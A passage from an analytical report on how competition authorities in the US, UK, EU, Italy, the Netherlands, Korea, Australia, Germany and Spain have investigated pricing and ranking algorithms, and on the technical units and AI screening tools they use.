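The Department needed more technical knowledge to write these terms than to allege the offence. It had to understand the software fairly well, including that training a model and running it are separate stages, so a ban on live data would not remove what the model had learned from earlier data. The limit on geography partly addresses this. A model trained on last year's rents in one neighbourhood could still help landlords there keep their rents aligned, whereas an effect estimated for the whole of North Carolina reveals much less about the building across the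 street. But nobody had to explain why the software recommended $1,680 for a particular flat.

A court-appointed monitor checks compliance. RealPage must also adopt an antitrust compliance policy and cooperate with the government in the rest of the litigation. A monitor can readily check most of the terms because they restrict inputs, which an engineer can trace even if the model is opaque. The term about aligned prices is harder to check because a monitor would have to decide whether the software was coordinating landlords or just recommending similar prices for similar buildings.

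In *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute asked how the settlement terms would stop RealPage from coordinating the exchange of data and setting common pricing rules. It also asked how much "Owner Inputted Data", a category of competitors' data, the software could still use when recommending rents. Common rules seem the more serious concern for opaque systems, because if hundreds of landlords use one model, their rents may rise and fall together even if no confidential data passes between them.

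Landlords can also still learn from public prices. In another judgment in the same litigation, the US Department of Justice defined public data to include the asking rent that a landlord gives to anyone who reasonably appears to be a prospective renter. This is sensible, because renters need to see prices too. But Alder's and Birch's agents used only public prices, so a restriction that exempts public data would not have affected them.

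The court appears to have approved the settlement. US law requires the government to publish such a settlement for comment before a judge decides whether it is in the public interest. PolicyRisk's *United States et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2026) lists the government's response to the comments. The later judgment that defines public data also refers to the RealPage judgment as "entered", which means the court has made it binding. That is good evidence of approval but not proof, because lawyers can draft such a definition before the judge rules.

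The government has also settled with landlords one at a time. Under terms that the US Department of Justice (2025) published in January of that year, Cortland had to stop using outside pricing software or accept a compliance monitor, and it had to help the government with the remaining litigation. Greystar settled in August, agreeing in the US Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment and Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) not to use pricing software that relies on competitors' sensitive data. The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains a further settlement, reached by July 2026, with the landlord Willow Bridge. A duty to cooperate like Cortland's works a little like leniency, because a defendant that settles has to help the government against those that haven't, but it is useful only if the defendant's staff know something relevant. The controversy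 over RealPage has also prompted some states to pass their own laws on pricing algorithms.

### Hotels that share a data service

The UK's hotel case also concerns shared data. The CMA suspects that Hilton, IHG and Marriott shared competitively sensitive information through STR, a hotel data tool owned by CoStar. It is investigating all four companies in a case it opened on 24 February 2026 and announced on 2 March.

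In a statement quoted in BTN Europe's *UK's CMA launches investigation into Hilton, IHG and Marriott*, CoStar said it was surprised by the CMA's interest in a benchmarking platform that companies and governments had used for decades. IHG promised to cooperate. Plaintiffs in a US class action had already sued STR, CoStar and six large hotel companies over the platform in February 2024.

Benchmarking compares a business with its competitors, and how much it reveals about them depends on the detail of the data. A hotel that sees that ten competitors charged an average of £150 last month learns little about any one of them. But if the average covers only two hotels, and one belongs to the first hotel's chain and charged £140, the other must have charged £160. The CMA could work out whether an average revealed a competitor's prices from the reports that the hotels received. It would want to know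 how many hotels each average covered, how old the figures were and whether they included future bookings. It would have to explain an opaque algorithm only if it also wanted to show how the data changed a hotel's prices.

PolicyRisk also lists a 2026 settlement with Agri Stats, a similar service that the US government accused of passing price information between competing meat companies. Agri Stats agreed to share older, less detailed data and to make it public.

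The CMA is at a much earlier stage with the hotels. According to its *Suspected anti-competitive conduct in relation to hotel accommodation services* (2026), the CMA scheduled information gathering for February to August. In June, it had not yet decided whether it had enough evidence for a Statement of Objections.

### The European Commission's confidential investigations

The European Commission may be looking at cases closer to that of Alder and Birch, but it has disclosed very little. In July 2025, a senior official confirmed that it was conducting several investigations into algorithmic pricing, according to Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic pricing emerges as enforcement priority for EU and UK antitrust regulators* (2025). Freshfields' *EU steps up on algorithmic pricing cartels* identifies the official as Linsey McCallum, a deputy director-general, and notes that she did not name any companies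 or industries.

McCallum told a conference in Washington in March 2026 that a "large-scale exercise" had picked up what looked like "red flags", and perhaps some anomalous pricing, according to MLex. None of the investigations had become a public case by then. The law firm Paul Weiss described them that month as multiple and confidential.

Some of these flags may be false alarms, but the Commission has not published enough information to estimate how many. It is also unclear whether the flags were based on prices, the design of the software, or both.

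McCallum was fairly confident that EU rules can cover algorithms that facilitate contact between competitors. This would help in a case like RealPage, where a supplier connects the firms, but less so if two agents have only monitored each other's public prices.

### Airline fares in Italy

The Italian competition authority, AGCM, first conducted an ordinary cartel investigation into flights between Sicily and Rome, Milan, Turin and Bologna. It found no evidence that unlawful coordination explained the fares, according to Trasporti-Italia's *Antitrust*. In November 2023, it opened a separate inquiry into the pricing algorithms used on routes to Sicily and Sardinia. In a legal commentary, Barbano (2025) calls this the first inquiry of its kind since a 2023 law extended the authority's powers.

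The final report is AGCM's *Algoritmi di prezzo nel trasporto aereo passeggeri sulle rotte nazionali* (2025). The authority asked the main airlines how their systems worked and collected more than 20 million prices of tickets sold. It compared the island routes with similar routes elsewhere. It also ran a sock-puppet audit, in which investigators create fictitious customers and compare what a website offers them.

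The audit found essentially no sign that fares depended on a customer's device, operating system or browsing history. It found that some airlines kept two or more prices active for the same flight and assigned them to customers at random to measure how demand responded. Those experiments could give an authority much of the sales evidence that a regret audit needs.

There was little AI to audit. Managers still defined a set of fare classes in advance, and the system moved tickets between classes according to demand and how full the flight was. Several airlines were testing machine learning, but only for certain functions or routes.

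AGCM found no collusion, either in how the algorithms worked or in how prices moved. The airlines' systems differed in their rules, their inputs and how often analysts intervened by hand. On the same market, the most expensive airline's average fare could be about 80% higher than the cheapest one's. That is reasonable evidence against close coordination, though AGCM also described the markets as fairly concentrated, with few airlines.

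The high fares that annoyed the public were rare. A one-way ticket cost about €70 on average in 2023, and roughly 80% of passengers paid less than €100. Just before Christmas, however, more than half of passengers to Sicily paid over €150. The airlines explained that they plan capacity months ahead and that demand peaks on all their routes at once, so they can't easily move aircraft to the islands for a few days. AGCM found similar prices on the most comparable routes, including at peak times, which suggests that the islands had no special problem.

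It is less clear how much the algorithms contributed to those prices. After the preliminary report in 2024, the consumer group Adiconsum Sardegna complained that AGCM could not determine this, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Flights to Sardinia, the Antitrust confirms heavy increases in summer*. The methods in the final report would not fully answer that complaint. AGCM inferred how the algorithms worked from the airlines' answers and the resulting fares, but managers had chosen the fare classes, so the fares reflected their decisions as well as the effect of the software. Comparing island routes with other routes does not separate the two either, because each airline used the same system on all its routes. AGCM could have separated them by rerunning past bookings through an airline's system with one rule changed.

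Complaints continued in the summer of 2026, when a Palermo association asked AGCM to examine the airlines' automated systems, as reported in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Dear Voli, complaint lodged with the Competition Authority*.

### Airline fares in the Netherlands

When the Dutch authority, ACM, consulted on its methods, it said it wanted to understand how computers set consumer prices in practice and had chosen airlines partly because it expected to be able to collect enough data (ACM, 2025). It did not suspect anybody of breaking the law. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) expected ACM to ask airlines for data for a price analysis and to study how consumers decide when to buy.

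ACM published its results in September 2026. *Market watchdog calls for transparency on AI in price setting* (Darroch, 2026) reports that some seats had 35 different prices and that a third of tickets cost 40% more than the average. If the average ticket cost €100, a third of passengers would have paid €140 and the rest an average of €80. This spread is compatible with competition, since airlines have long charged more for late bookings and busy flights.

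Like AGCM, the Dutch authority found no evidence that customers could get a different fare by changing device or browsing privately. Its chairman, Martijn Snoep, said in EenVandaag's *Kan ik een betere deal krijgen?* (2026) that investigators had looked at how the algorithms worked and talked to experts, including the airlines' own pricing managers. Interviews were a sensible method here because the managers understood their systems, and the Italian sock-puppet tests support the same conclusion. Interviews would work less well if an AI agent had learned to treat some customers differently without any manager knowing.

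ACM called on companies to be more open about how they set prices and to explain which factors influence their algorithms. A firm with an opaque system could list the inputs but might not know how much each one mattered. ACM was not looking for collusion, so its results don't help determine whether the airlines' algorithms weakened competition.

### Whether anyone has proved autonomous collusion

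No competition authority appears to have proved collusion that no human arranged. The CMA proved a deal between two poster sellers, and the electronics cases were about pressure from manufacturers. RealPage's settlement left the allegations undecided, and they concerned landlords who chose to share data. Germany's case about Amazon's price controls concerns how a dominant platform treats its sellers.

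An authority investigating Alder and Birch would have no evidence of this kind. It could collect millions of prices, as AGCM did, but it would probably also have to experiment on the agents. The Italian sock-puppet test is the closest precedent in these cases, but it varied the customer, and a test for collusion would have to vary the competitor's price.

Existing tools have arguably been enough. None of these cases failed because an authority could not explain an algorithm. Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice expects automation to leave investigators more records and more witnesses, and the RealPage case fits that description. The Italian inquiry also suggests that firms have been slower to adopt AI pricing than the public debate implies. If most pricing software still follows rules written by managers, there may have been little autonomous collusion to find.

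The opposite view is that authorities have found only the easy cases, because they have mostly investigated where people could point them to a problem. Suppose human deals keep prices high in ten markets and independent AI agents do so in another ten. If confessions and complaints expose three of the human deals and none of the AI cases, the public record will show three cases, all arranged by people, just as it would if the ten AI markets did not exist.

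So we cannot infer from the record how common autonomous collusion is. The study of German petrol stations suggests that software can weaken competition without leaving direct evidence of wrongdoing. The study covers only one industry, and something other than collusion may have weakened competition there, but it makes the first view harder to accept as a general reassurance.

The Commission's large-scale exercise could provide better evidence if it chose markets without waiting for a complaint. It would be especially useful for the Commission to publish how many red flags had an ordinary explanation such as rising costs, how many were traced to contact between people, and how many it still could not explain. It could do this without naming any company.

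## Investigations of ranking and other platform algorithms

Competition authorities have analysed ranking algorithms in more depth than pricing algorithms. A ranking normally belongs to one firm, so the authority does not have to prove an understanding between rivals. In most ranking cases, it did not have to prove a motive either. It can also measure the result by a product's position on the page.

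### Google Shopping

In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its price-comparison service, Google Shopping, in its general search results. Google placed Google Shopping at or near the top of the page and exempted it from the ordinary search algorithms that ranked competing comparison services and tended to push them down. The Commission's fact sheet, reproduced by EUbusiness, identifies at least two algorithms, dating from 2004 and 2011, that demoted competing services.

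The Commission obtained 5.2 terabytes of real search results covering about 1.7 billion queries, or about 3 kilobytes per query, so storing the evidence was hardly an obstacle. The Commission found that even the highest-ranked competitor appeared, on average, on page four of the results.

The Commission then had to show that a result's position affected how many clicks it received. The ten results on the first page received about 95% of all clicks on ordinary results, including about 35% for the top one. The first result on page two received about 1%. These figures alone are weak evidence, because Google presumably puts the most relevant results first. But the Commission also had evidence that moving the top result to third place cut its clicks by about half, which relevance cannot explain because only the position had changed.

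After the demotions, visits to certain rival sites fell suddenly by 85% in the UK, up to 92% in Germany and 80% in France, and the Commission could not explain the falls by other factors. Visits to Google's own service rose 45-fold in the UK over the whole period. The sudden falls seem much better evidence than the growth, because a service that starts small can grow 45-fold for many reasons.

The Commission did not have to explain why Google's algorithms gave a site a particular score. According to the fact sheet, it objected to Google using its dominance in search to favour its own service, not to the design of the algorithms or to demotion as such. The formal finding, quoted in the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Judgment (Preliminary Issue)* (2025), is that Google broke the law by "positioning and displaying more favourably" its own service. The Commission did have documents suggesting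 a motive, including a 2006 admission that the service, then called Froogle, "simply doesn't work", but the finding concerns Google's conduct, not its intent. The EU Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024.

The Commission ordered Google to apply the same processes and methods to competitors as to itself. That order would be harder to enforce against a ranking system that had learned its own strategy. If a platform ranked every service with one model trained to maximise revenue, investigators would find no rule exempting the platform's own service, but the model might have learned to put that service first. To detect this, they would need to rerun past searches through the model with only the service's name changed.

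### Two experts on Trivago's algorithm

Trivago, a hotel price comparison website, displayed one offer for each hotel prominently in green, above or beside the others. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Trivago in August 2018, according to CMO's *Trivago breaches Australian consumer law with misleading price claims*. The ACCC alleged that customers would think the green offer was the cheapest, or better in some other way, when Trivago had chosen it mainly for the fee that the booking site paid for each click. This was a consumer law case, so the ACCC had to prove that the display was misleading, not that it harmed competition.

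The Federal Court of Australia's trial judgment in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020) describes the evidence in unusual detail. The experts' material included source code and Trivago's data for four cities on three dates. They agreed on how the algorithm worked. It scored each offer based on the price, the fee and several other inputs, and selected the offer with the highest score. It also removed offers whose fee was below a confidential minimum, however cheap the room was.

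The two experts disagreed about which input mattered most. Victor Bajanov, the ACCC's expert, trained a machine-learning model to predict which offers had won. David Parkes, Trivago's expert, used Trivago's own formula and measured what happened when he changed the inputs.

| | Bajanov | Parkes |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | What explains which offers won on those dates? | How would changing an input affect which offer wins? |
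| Importance of the fee | 52.9% to 59.2% | 33.8% to 44.8% |
| Importance of the price | 0.7% to 1.0% | 45.5% to 60.0% |

Both sets of numbers can be right. Suppose the score were ten times the fee minus the price, and three sites offered the same room:

- $200 with a $1 fee, for a score of −190
- $201 with a $2 fee, for a score of −181
- $260 with a $3 fee, for a score of −230

The $201 offer wins, beating the $200 offer only because its fee is higher. If the site offering it raised its price by $20, it would lose. An offer needs a competitive price to have a chance of winning, and the fee determines which of the competitively priced offers wins.

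The judge saw that the experts had answered different questions and decided that he did not need to choose between them, because the facts they agreed on were enough. In 66.8% of listings, Trivago had highlighted an offer that was not the cheapest. When it did so, a difference in fees explained the choice more than anything else, and the algorithm took no account of features such as free breakfast. The highlighted price was often close to the lowest, which limited the effect on customers. It was within 1% of the lowest in 63.1% of listings, but more than 10% higher in about 12%.

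Trivago also argued that a high fee signals a good offer, because a site that expects many visitors to book can afford to pay more per click. Parkes found some support for this in a small sample of searches, where the highlighted offers tended to have better features. The judge was not persuaded, because neither expert knew how booking sites decided what to pay.

In *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020), Trivago complained on appeal that Bajanov had studied the algorithm's results instead of the algorithm itself. The Federal Court of Australia rejected this complaint because it saw no good reason why a court could not infer how an algorithm operates from its results. It also held that the ACCC did not need to prove that the fee was the main factor in Trivago's choice. Both points would help an authority facing an opaque system, at least in a case about misleading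 customers.

No Trivago employee gave evidence, and this hurt Trivago more than the ACCC. One input to the algorithm depended heavily on a "landing page score", which Trivago had described to booking sites as a measure of the quality of their web pages. The judge did not accept that the score worked that way, because nobody from the company had proved it. The appeal judges added that the algorithm's operation was "peculiarly within the knowledge of Trivago", which had not given even its own expert everything he needed. A firm with an opaque AI system might genuinely have no employee who could explain it, but once the authority had proved a misleading result, the lack of an explanation would probably hurt the firm.

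Trivago later had to pay A$44.7 million in penalties. It admitted receiving about A$58 million in fees from clicks on offers that were not the cheapest, according to the ACCC's *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties*.

### Naver and the five changes

The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) had less success in its cases. Naver, South Korea's dominant search company, runs both a price-comparison service and an online marketplace called Smart Store. In October 2020 the KFTC fined Naver 26.6 billion won for altering its search algorithm to favour products sold on Smart Store. According to the KFTC's account, published by the OECD, Smart Store's market share increased significantly after the change.

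The Seoul High Court agreed with the KFTC, but in October 2025 the Supreme Court of Korea (2025) set that ruling aside. It held that even a dominant platform has no general duty to treat competitors' products like its own. The KFTC had to prove a specific risk to competition and an intention to restrict it. If the KFTC could prove that competition had been harmed, a court could presume the intention.

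The Supreme Court was not satisfied on either point. Smart Store had grown faster than its competitors, but that may have been because it was a better service or because the whole market was growing. Competing marketplaces had increased their sales and kept their sellers, and strong new marketplaces had entered. Relatively few of the competing marketplaces' sales came through Naver's comparison service. The European Commission had a stronger case on this point because it could link sudden losses of traffic to Google's demotions.

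The judges objected to the KFTC's choice of evidence for intention. Naver had changed its algorithm dozens of times during the period, and the KFTC had relied on five changes that favoured Smart Store. Naver claimed more than 50 improvements, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Responds to Fair Trade Commission Fine*. If a company makes 50 changes with no plan to favour anyone, and half of them happen to help its own shop, an investigator will have about 25 to choose from. The court also considered it normal for a search company to study how a change would affect its results, so it did not accept such internal research as proof of a bad motive.

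This seems a fair criticism, and an authority could meet it by measuring the effect of every change. But the total effect would not be conclusive, because the firm could hide a few deliberate changes among dozens of innocent ones. Investigators would also want to read what employees wrote about the changes that helped Smart Store most. If an AI system had made the changes itself, there might be nothing to read, and the KFTC would have to prove actual harm and ask the court to presume the rest.

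A second ruling, three weeks later, shows that even a clear rule in the code may not be enough to prove a violation. From 2017 to 2019, Naver's video search automatically gave extra points to videos from one section of its own service, Naver TV. The KFTC treated this as deceiving customers, but the Supreme Court of Korea (2025) ruled against the agency. Naver had screened those videos for quality, and the KFTC had not proved that viewers took them to be markedly better than others. The judges declined to rely on the Google Shopping decision because the market, the users and the law were different. An experiment that moved the same video up and down the page might have provided some of the missing evidence by showing whether position affected what people watched.

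Kim & Chang, the law firm that represented Naver, writes in IFLR's *South Korea* that the shopping judgment was the Supreme Court's first on self-preferencing by an online platform. The Seoul High Court began rehearing the case on 30 April 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Naver self-preferencing case resumes in South Korea after Supreme Court remand*).

### Coupang's rankings and reviews

The Naver judgment now affects a larger case against Coupang, a Korean online retailer that sells its own products alongside other sellers'. The KFTC alleged that Coupang manipulated its search results to keep at least 64,250 of its own products at the top between February 2019 and July 2023, according to KED Global's *Coupang fined $102 mn for alleged search algorithm manipulation*. It also accused Coupang of getting about 2,000 employees to post around 70,000 reviews of its private-label products, according to Asia Business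 Daily's *Coupang Readily Pays 162.8 Billion Won in Penalties*. A court suspended the KFTC's order to change this conduct, but not the fine.

*Coupang, KFTC clash over ranking algorithms in latest appeal hearing* (Lee, 2026) reports that, at a June 2026 hearing in Coupang's appeal, the company and the KFTC disagreed about what the Naver judgment meant and whether a ranking should reflect the platform's business judgment or a product's objective quality. If the court accepts that a ranking may reflect business judgment, the reviews may be the easier part of the case to prove. Customers do not expect a seller's staff to have written its reviews, and investigators can establish who wrote them without understanding the algorithm.

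### Amazon's price controls in Germany

On 5 February 2026 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Amazon from controlling the prices of independent sellers on amazon.de. The authority estimates that the platform accounts for about 60% of German online retail (Vimal, 2026, *German watchdog bars Amazon price caps, orders €59m disgorgement*).

Amazon's software checked sellers' prices in several ways. If it classified a price as too high, it could remove the offer or exclude it from the Buy Box, the highlighted field on a product's page. PPC Land's *Germany bans Amazon from controlling third-party seller prices on marketplace* describes one check that compared the seller's price with those of other online shops on an internal monitoring list. The Buy Box generates the vast majority of sales on the platform, so a seller excluded from it could keep its price but would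 lose most of its customers.

For example, a seller might list a kettle at €30 when a shop on Amazon's list charges €27. If the kettle costs the seller €28, including Amazon's commission, the seller can either match the lower price and lose €1 on each sale or keep its price and sell very few. The Bundeskartellamt was concerned that sellers might have to sell below cost, according to Jones Day's *German Competition Authority Fines Amazon for Allegedly Influencing Prices of Third-Party Sellers* (2026).

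In its preliminary assessment, the Bundeskartellamt argued that Amazon could deter other shops from cutting their prices by systematically matching the lowest price found elsewhere. Fast price-matching software can have the same effect when several firms use it, but this case concerned a single dominant firm.

The authority also found that Amazon disclosed too little about how the checks worked and told affected sellers too little. Amazon presumably knew its own rules, so it could have explained them. If a machine-learning model decided which prices were too high, Amazon might be unable to give a seller the reason. It could still run the model on a series of lower prices and tell the seller the highest one that would restore the offer to the Buy Box. That price would probably be more useful to the seller than a list of the model's inputs, although it would not explain the decision.

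Amazon may still intervene in narrowly defined cases such as excessive pricing, according to Retail Systems' *German regulator bans Amazon price controls and orders €59m repayment*. Jones Day notes that the authority did not explain in its press release when a price would be excessive, even though the case was partly about transparency.

The Bundeskartellamt ordered Amazon to hand over about €59 million in economic benefits, an initial estimate because the conduct was continuing. It relied on the general rules against abuse of dominance and on a special German regime for the most powerful digital firms. Four days after the decision, Leaders League's *Amazon ordered to repay €59 million by German regulator* (2026) reported that Amazon had said it would appeal. The appeal would go directly to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which upheld Amazon's designation under the special regime in April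 2024.

### How long the cases took

These investigations were slow compared with the systems they examined. The Google Shopping investigation formally opened in November 2010, a year after a complaint by the British search company Foundem, according to King & Wood Mallesons' *Not the result Google was searching for following expensive EC shopping spree*. The KFTC closed its first investigation of Naver in 2014 in return for commitments. It began a second after the Google decision of June 2017, according to Wolters Kluwer's *A Cursory Overview of Self-Preferencing in Korea*. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Cartel Office prohibited Amazon from applying price control mechanisms* starts its timeline of the Amazon case in November 2022.

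| Case | Time to first decision | The system during the case | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Shopping | 6 years 7 months | A second demoting algorithm arrived in 2011 | Upheld in 2024 |
| Trivago | 17 months from the start of the lawsuit | Four versions of the website between December 2016 and September 2019 | Appeal dismissed in 2020, penalty set in 2022 |
| Naver Shopping | At most 3 years 4 months | Dozens of changes over the period under investigation | Back at the Seoul High Court in 2026 |
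| Amazon | 3 years 3 months | Price controls still in use at the time of the decision | Appeal announced in February 2026 |

A system that changed once a month would go through about 39 versions during the Amazon case and 79 during the Google Shopping investigation. Slow cases were still workable because the conduct lasted. Google kept exempting its own service for years, so changes to the rest of its algorithm mattered less.

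The Trivago case depended on similar continuity. All three days of data came from before the end of April 2018, but the court found that Trivago had misled customers until September 2019. Parkes's searches in July and August 2019 gave some reassurance that the earlier data still applied, because Trivago was still highlighting offers that were not the cheapest. An authority could not safely infer the same about an AI model that its supplier had replaced several times in between.

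A clearer legal rule can shorten an investigation. In July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €460 million under the Digital Markets Act for favouring its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results. PPC Land's *EU fines Google 890 million euros* (2026) reports that the investigation had begun just over two years earlier. Under the Act, the Commission did not have to prove an effect on competition, as it had in 2017. The Commission also knew a good deal about Google's search engine already, which may have helped shorten the investigation.

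### What would change with an opaque AI system

Some of the methods in these cases would work as well on an opaque system. The Commission could count how often Google's service appeared above its competitors without knowing why, and Bajanov needed only the inputs and results to build his model. Parkes's method would also work if he could run the system with altered inputs. It might not matter much either if no engineer could explain the system, since the ACCC won without hearing from any.

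Losing clear dates for algorithm changes would be a more serious problem. When visits to a competitor fall by 85% just after a platform changes its algorithm, the timing helps to show the cause. If a system adjusts a little every day, there is no clear before and after, so the authority would have to create a comparison by running saved versions of the system or testing different rankings on live users.

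Innocent explanations would also be harder to rule out. Because the experts knew all the inputs to Trivago's algorithm, they could agree that it ignored free breakfast. A language model that reads the full description of every offer might take breakfast, the view and hundreds of other details into account. Trivago could then argue that the model had highlighted more expensive rooms because they were better, and the ACCC would have to test that claim by changing one detail of an offer at a time.

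Even a product's ranking might no longer be available to measure if a shopping assistant recommends one kettle in a conversation instead of listing several. An authority could put thousands of typical questions to the assistant and count its recommendations. But if the answers depended on each customer's earlier conversations, the authority would need the firm's records to find out what real customers had seen.

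In the Trivago case, what the algorithm displayed was most of the offence, because highlighting a more expensive offer misled people who expected the best one. Alder and Birch present a different difficulty, which has little to do with opacity. However well the CMA analysed the two pricing agents, it would still need to prove an agreement or concerted practice.

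## Expert staff and AI tools inside the authorities

To test Alder's and Birch's agents, the CMA would need people who could copy the software, simulate the market and defend the results against the retailers' experts. Competition authorities have long employed lawyers and economists, and the larger ones have added technical units.

### The technical units

A 2025 compendium by the G7 competition authorities describes most of the units in this table. The details for Spain come from a paper by staff of its competition authority, the CNMC, for the OECD's *Latin American and Caribbean Competition Forum* (2024).

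| Authority | Technical unit | Skills | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA | Data, Technology and Insight directorate, which grew out of a unit set up in 2019 | Data science, engineering, AI, behavioural science, digital forensics | Supports most cases and builds detection tools |
| European Commission | Data Analysis and Technology Unit | AI, data science, intelligence analysis, IT forensics, law, economics | Gathers leads and helps to analyse firms' AI systems |
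| US Federal Trade Commission | Office of Technology, set up in 2023 | Software and security engineering, machine learning, interface design, social science | Advises on what evidence to demand and what remedies to seek |
| France's Autorité de la concurrence | Digital Economy Unit, set up in 2020 | Engineering, data science, law, economics | Builds tools for particular cases |
| Spain's CNMC | Economic Intelligence Unit, at work since 2018 | Data science, engineering, economics, competition law | Searches for bid rigging and helps to plan inspections |

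The US Department of Justice also employs data scientists and other technologists alongside its lawyers and economists.

The Commission's unit has the most relevant role, which is to help investigators work out how a company's AI system makes decisions so they can uncover strategies that might be anticompetitive. In 2025 the Commission was still recruiting the chief technology officer who would oversee the unit. The Federal Trade Commission told the G7 that its Office of Technology has limited resources and concentrates on the cases where technical expertise is most useful.

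### Headcount and money

The CMA's workforce fell from 1,145 full-time equivalents to 988 in the year to November 2025, after it offered staff a voluntary exit scheme (Menon, 2026, *Workforce at UK CMA shrinks 14% amid exit program*). The CMA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) gives a total of around 1,000 people at the end of March 2026. These figures cover the whole organisation, so they don't show how the number of technical staff changed.

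In January 2025, a new regime for the most powerful technology firms gave the CMA power to order tests of their systems. The CMA's Digital Markets Unit, which oversees the regime, then lost 16% of its staff in just over a year. Menon (2026) obtained this figure under freedom of information law for *Digital markets unit at UK's CMA has shrunk*.

Spain's Economic Intelligence Unit has grown at a rate of 40% in recent years, though it started as a very small team. In an earlier note for the OECD, Spain said that finding cases without a tip-off takes considerable investment in hiring and training. In the OECD's *Data Screening Tools for Competition Investigations* (2022), Brazil, which began building screening tools in 2014, also listed hiring and training suitable civil servants among its challenges.

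How outmatched an authority is depends on whom it is investigating. The CMA puts its average annual costs for 2023 to 2026 at £133.6 million. A company with worldwide turnover of £25 billion, the threshold in the UK's digital markets regime, takes in that much in about two days. But a retailer like Alder may have nobody who understands its pricing agent. The CMA's specialists could soon know more about the agent than Alder does, though they would still be outmatched by the agent's supplier.

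Two engineers, an economist and a forensics specialist could probably run the test of the two agents in a few months. An authority of 1,000 people can spare them for one case, but 20 such cases at once would need 80 people, most of them with skills that AI companies also want. Authorities therefore have a strong reason to automate some of the work.

### How BRAVA classifies bids

The Spanish competition authority's main AI tool is BRAVA, short for Bid Rigging Algorithm for Vigilance in Antitrust. Bid rigging is collusion in which companies decide in advance which of them will win a contract, and the others may submit bids they intend to lose.

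The CNMC began by collecting data, and by August 2024 its database held more than 3.5 million public contracts. It also includes losing bids, which the CNMC receives through a private channel. A 2023 agreement added official company records, such as addresses and main shareholders.

Losing bids are useful evidence because they can look artificial. Suppose a company wins a road-repair contract with a bid of €100,000, and three others bid €109,000, €110,000 and €111,000. The losing bids are much closer to each other than to the winning bid, perhaps because those companies only had to make sure they lost. One tender like this proves nothing, but the same pattern in 50 tenders with the same bidders would be worth investigating.

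BRAVA calculates more than 20 screens for such patterns. Some come from academic research, and the CNMC developed others from its own experience. The tool also uses measures from a map of the links between companies, their managers and the sectors they work in.

The CNMC then used supervised machine learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Staff labelled bids from tenders where they had found collusion and added bids they considered competitive. They trained several models on part of this collection and tested them on the rest. The models classified at least 90% of the test bids correctly, according to the OECD paper.

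That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of bids in the test. If 95% of the bids were competitive, a program that labelled every bid competitive would be right 95% of the time and detect no collusion. A court or a suspected company would need to know both the share of collusive bids that BRAVA detects and the share of competitive bids that it wrongly flags.

Some of the bids labelled "competitive" may also have come from undiscovered cartels, and BRAVA would then learn to classify their behaviour as normal. The test would be too easy if it included bids from the same cartels as the training data, because the models could succeed by recognising those cartels' habits. A better test would use a cartel absent from the training data.

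### BRAVA's results so far

In February 2026 the CNMC's president, Cani Fernández, said the authority had already used BRAVA in cases that led to sanctions, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Levelling the playing field?*. The law firm does not name the cases or describe what BRAVA contributed to them. BRAVA could have found an unsuspected cartel, or confirmed a tip and helped officials choose which offices to search.

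The CNMC designed BRAVA both to check tenders that a public body or whistle-blower has reported and to search whole sectors where nobody has complained. Checking reported tenders seems likely to be the more common use. OIReScon (2026), the office that supervises Spain's public procurement, counted six preliminary CNMC investigations into procurement open at the end of 2025. Five had started with a complaint or referral, and the CNMC had started one on its own initiative.

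Spain's CNMC has good reason to look for more cases itself. According to Mondaq's *Spanish competition enforcement in 2025 and outlook for 2026* (2026), none of its infringement decisions in 2025 originated from a leniency application, and such cases had stopped in mid-2023. However, OIReScon still counted three reports about procurement under the leniency programme in 2025.

BRAVA would be little help with Alder and Birch because it was trained on bids for public contracts, and two retailers selling coffee machines do not submit bids. A similar tool for shop prices would need labelled examples of autonomous collusion, but no authority appears to have proved a case. Researchers could train it on simulated markets instead, but it might then recognise only the kinds of collusion found in simulations.

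The CNMC has said it wants to improve its detection of algorithmic collusion. *La CNMC se arma con inteligencia artificial para detectar cárteles empresariales* (Economía Digital, July 2026) reported that the CNMC's intelligence unit was developing an AI model that would go further than its existing monitoring.

### AI tools at the CMA

The CMA is also using AI to look for bid rigging. McCann FitzGerald reports that the CMA's pilot, which covers public contracts, was described as successful. Public procurement accounts for nearly a third of UK public spending, so even a modest improvement could save a lot of money.

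The CMA also screens for algorithmic collusion, and it plans to continue both this and its screening for bid rigging. Bristows' *From AI pricing algorithms to public procurement* (2026) lists bid rigging and unlawful algorithmic collusion among the areas where the CMA will use AI under its 2026–27 plan. The CMA's March 2026 account of these tools gives no accuracy figures, so outsiders cannot tell from it how many markets without collusion the tools flag.

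The same account describes using AI agents to look for possible breaches of consumer law across the economy. For instance, an agent could visit a shop's website, put a product in the basket and record any compulsory fee that appears only at the checkout. The CMA then mentions that it had opened investigations into eight businesses and sent advisory letters to 100 others, but it does not say that the agents found any of them.

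Consumer law is a sensible place for authorities to start using AI agents, because an official can confirm a hidden fee on the screen in a minute. If an agent reported that the retailers Alder and Birch both charged £240, an official could confirm the prices just as quickly but would still not know whether the two were colluding.

### The Commission's search for price signals

The European Commission has used AI to choose whom to inspect. It suspected that tyre manufacturers were using public statements to tell each other about future prices. Its software analysed hundreds of thousands of statements and earnings calls, where managers discuss results with investors, and flagged possible signals. Officials then reviewed the flagged material, and the Commission inspected several manufacturers in January 2024. It later inspected a consultancy.

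The Commission also monitors public information about suppliers of pricing algorithms and their clients, according to the G7 compendium. This could reveal that several competitors use the same tool, perhaps because the supplier names them on its website. It would be less useful when competitors use separate agents, although the Commission could still learn when each firm adopted its agent and compare the firm's prices before and after.

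### What AI could do in an audit

Most of these tools help an authority decide which markets to examine, but it could also use AI for several tasks once it has chosen one.

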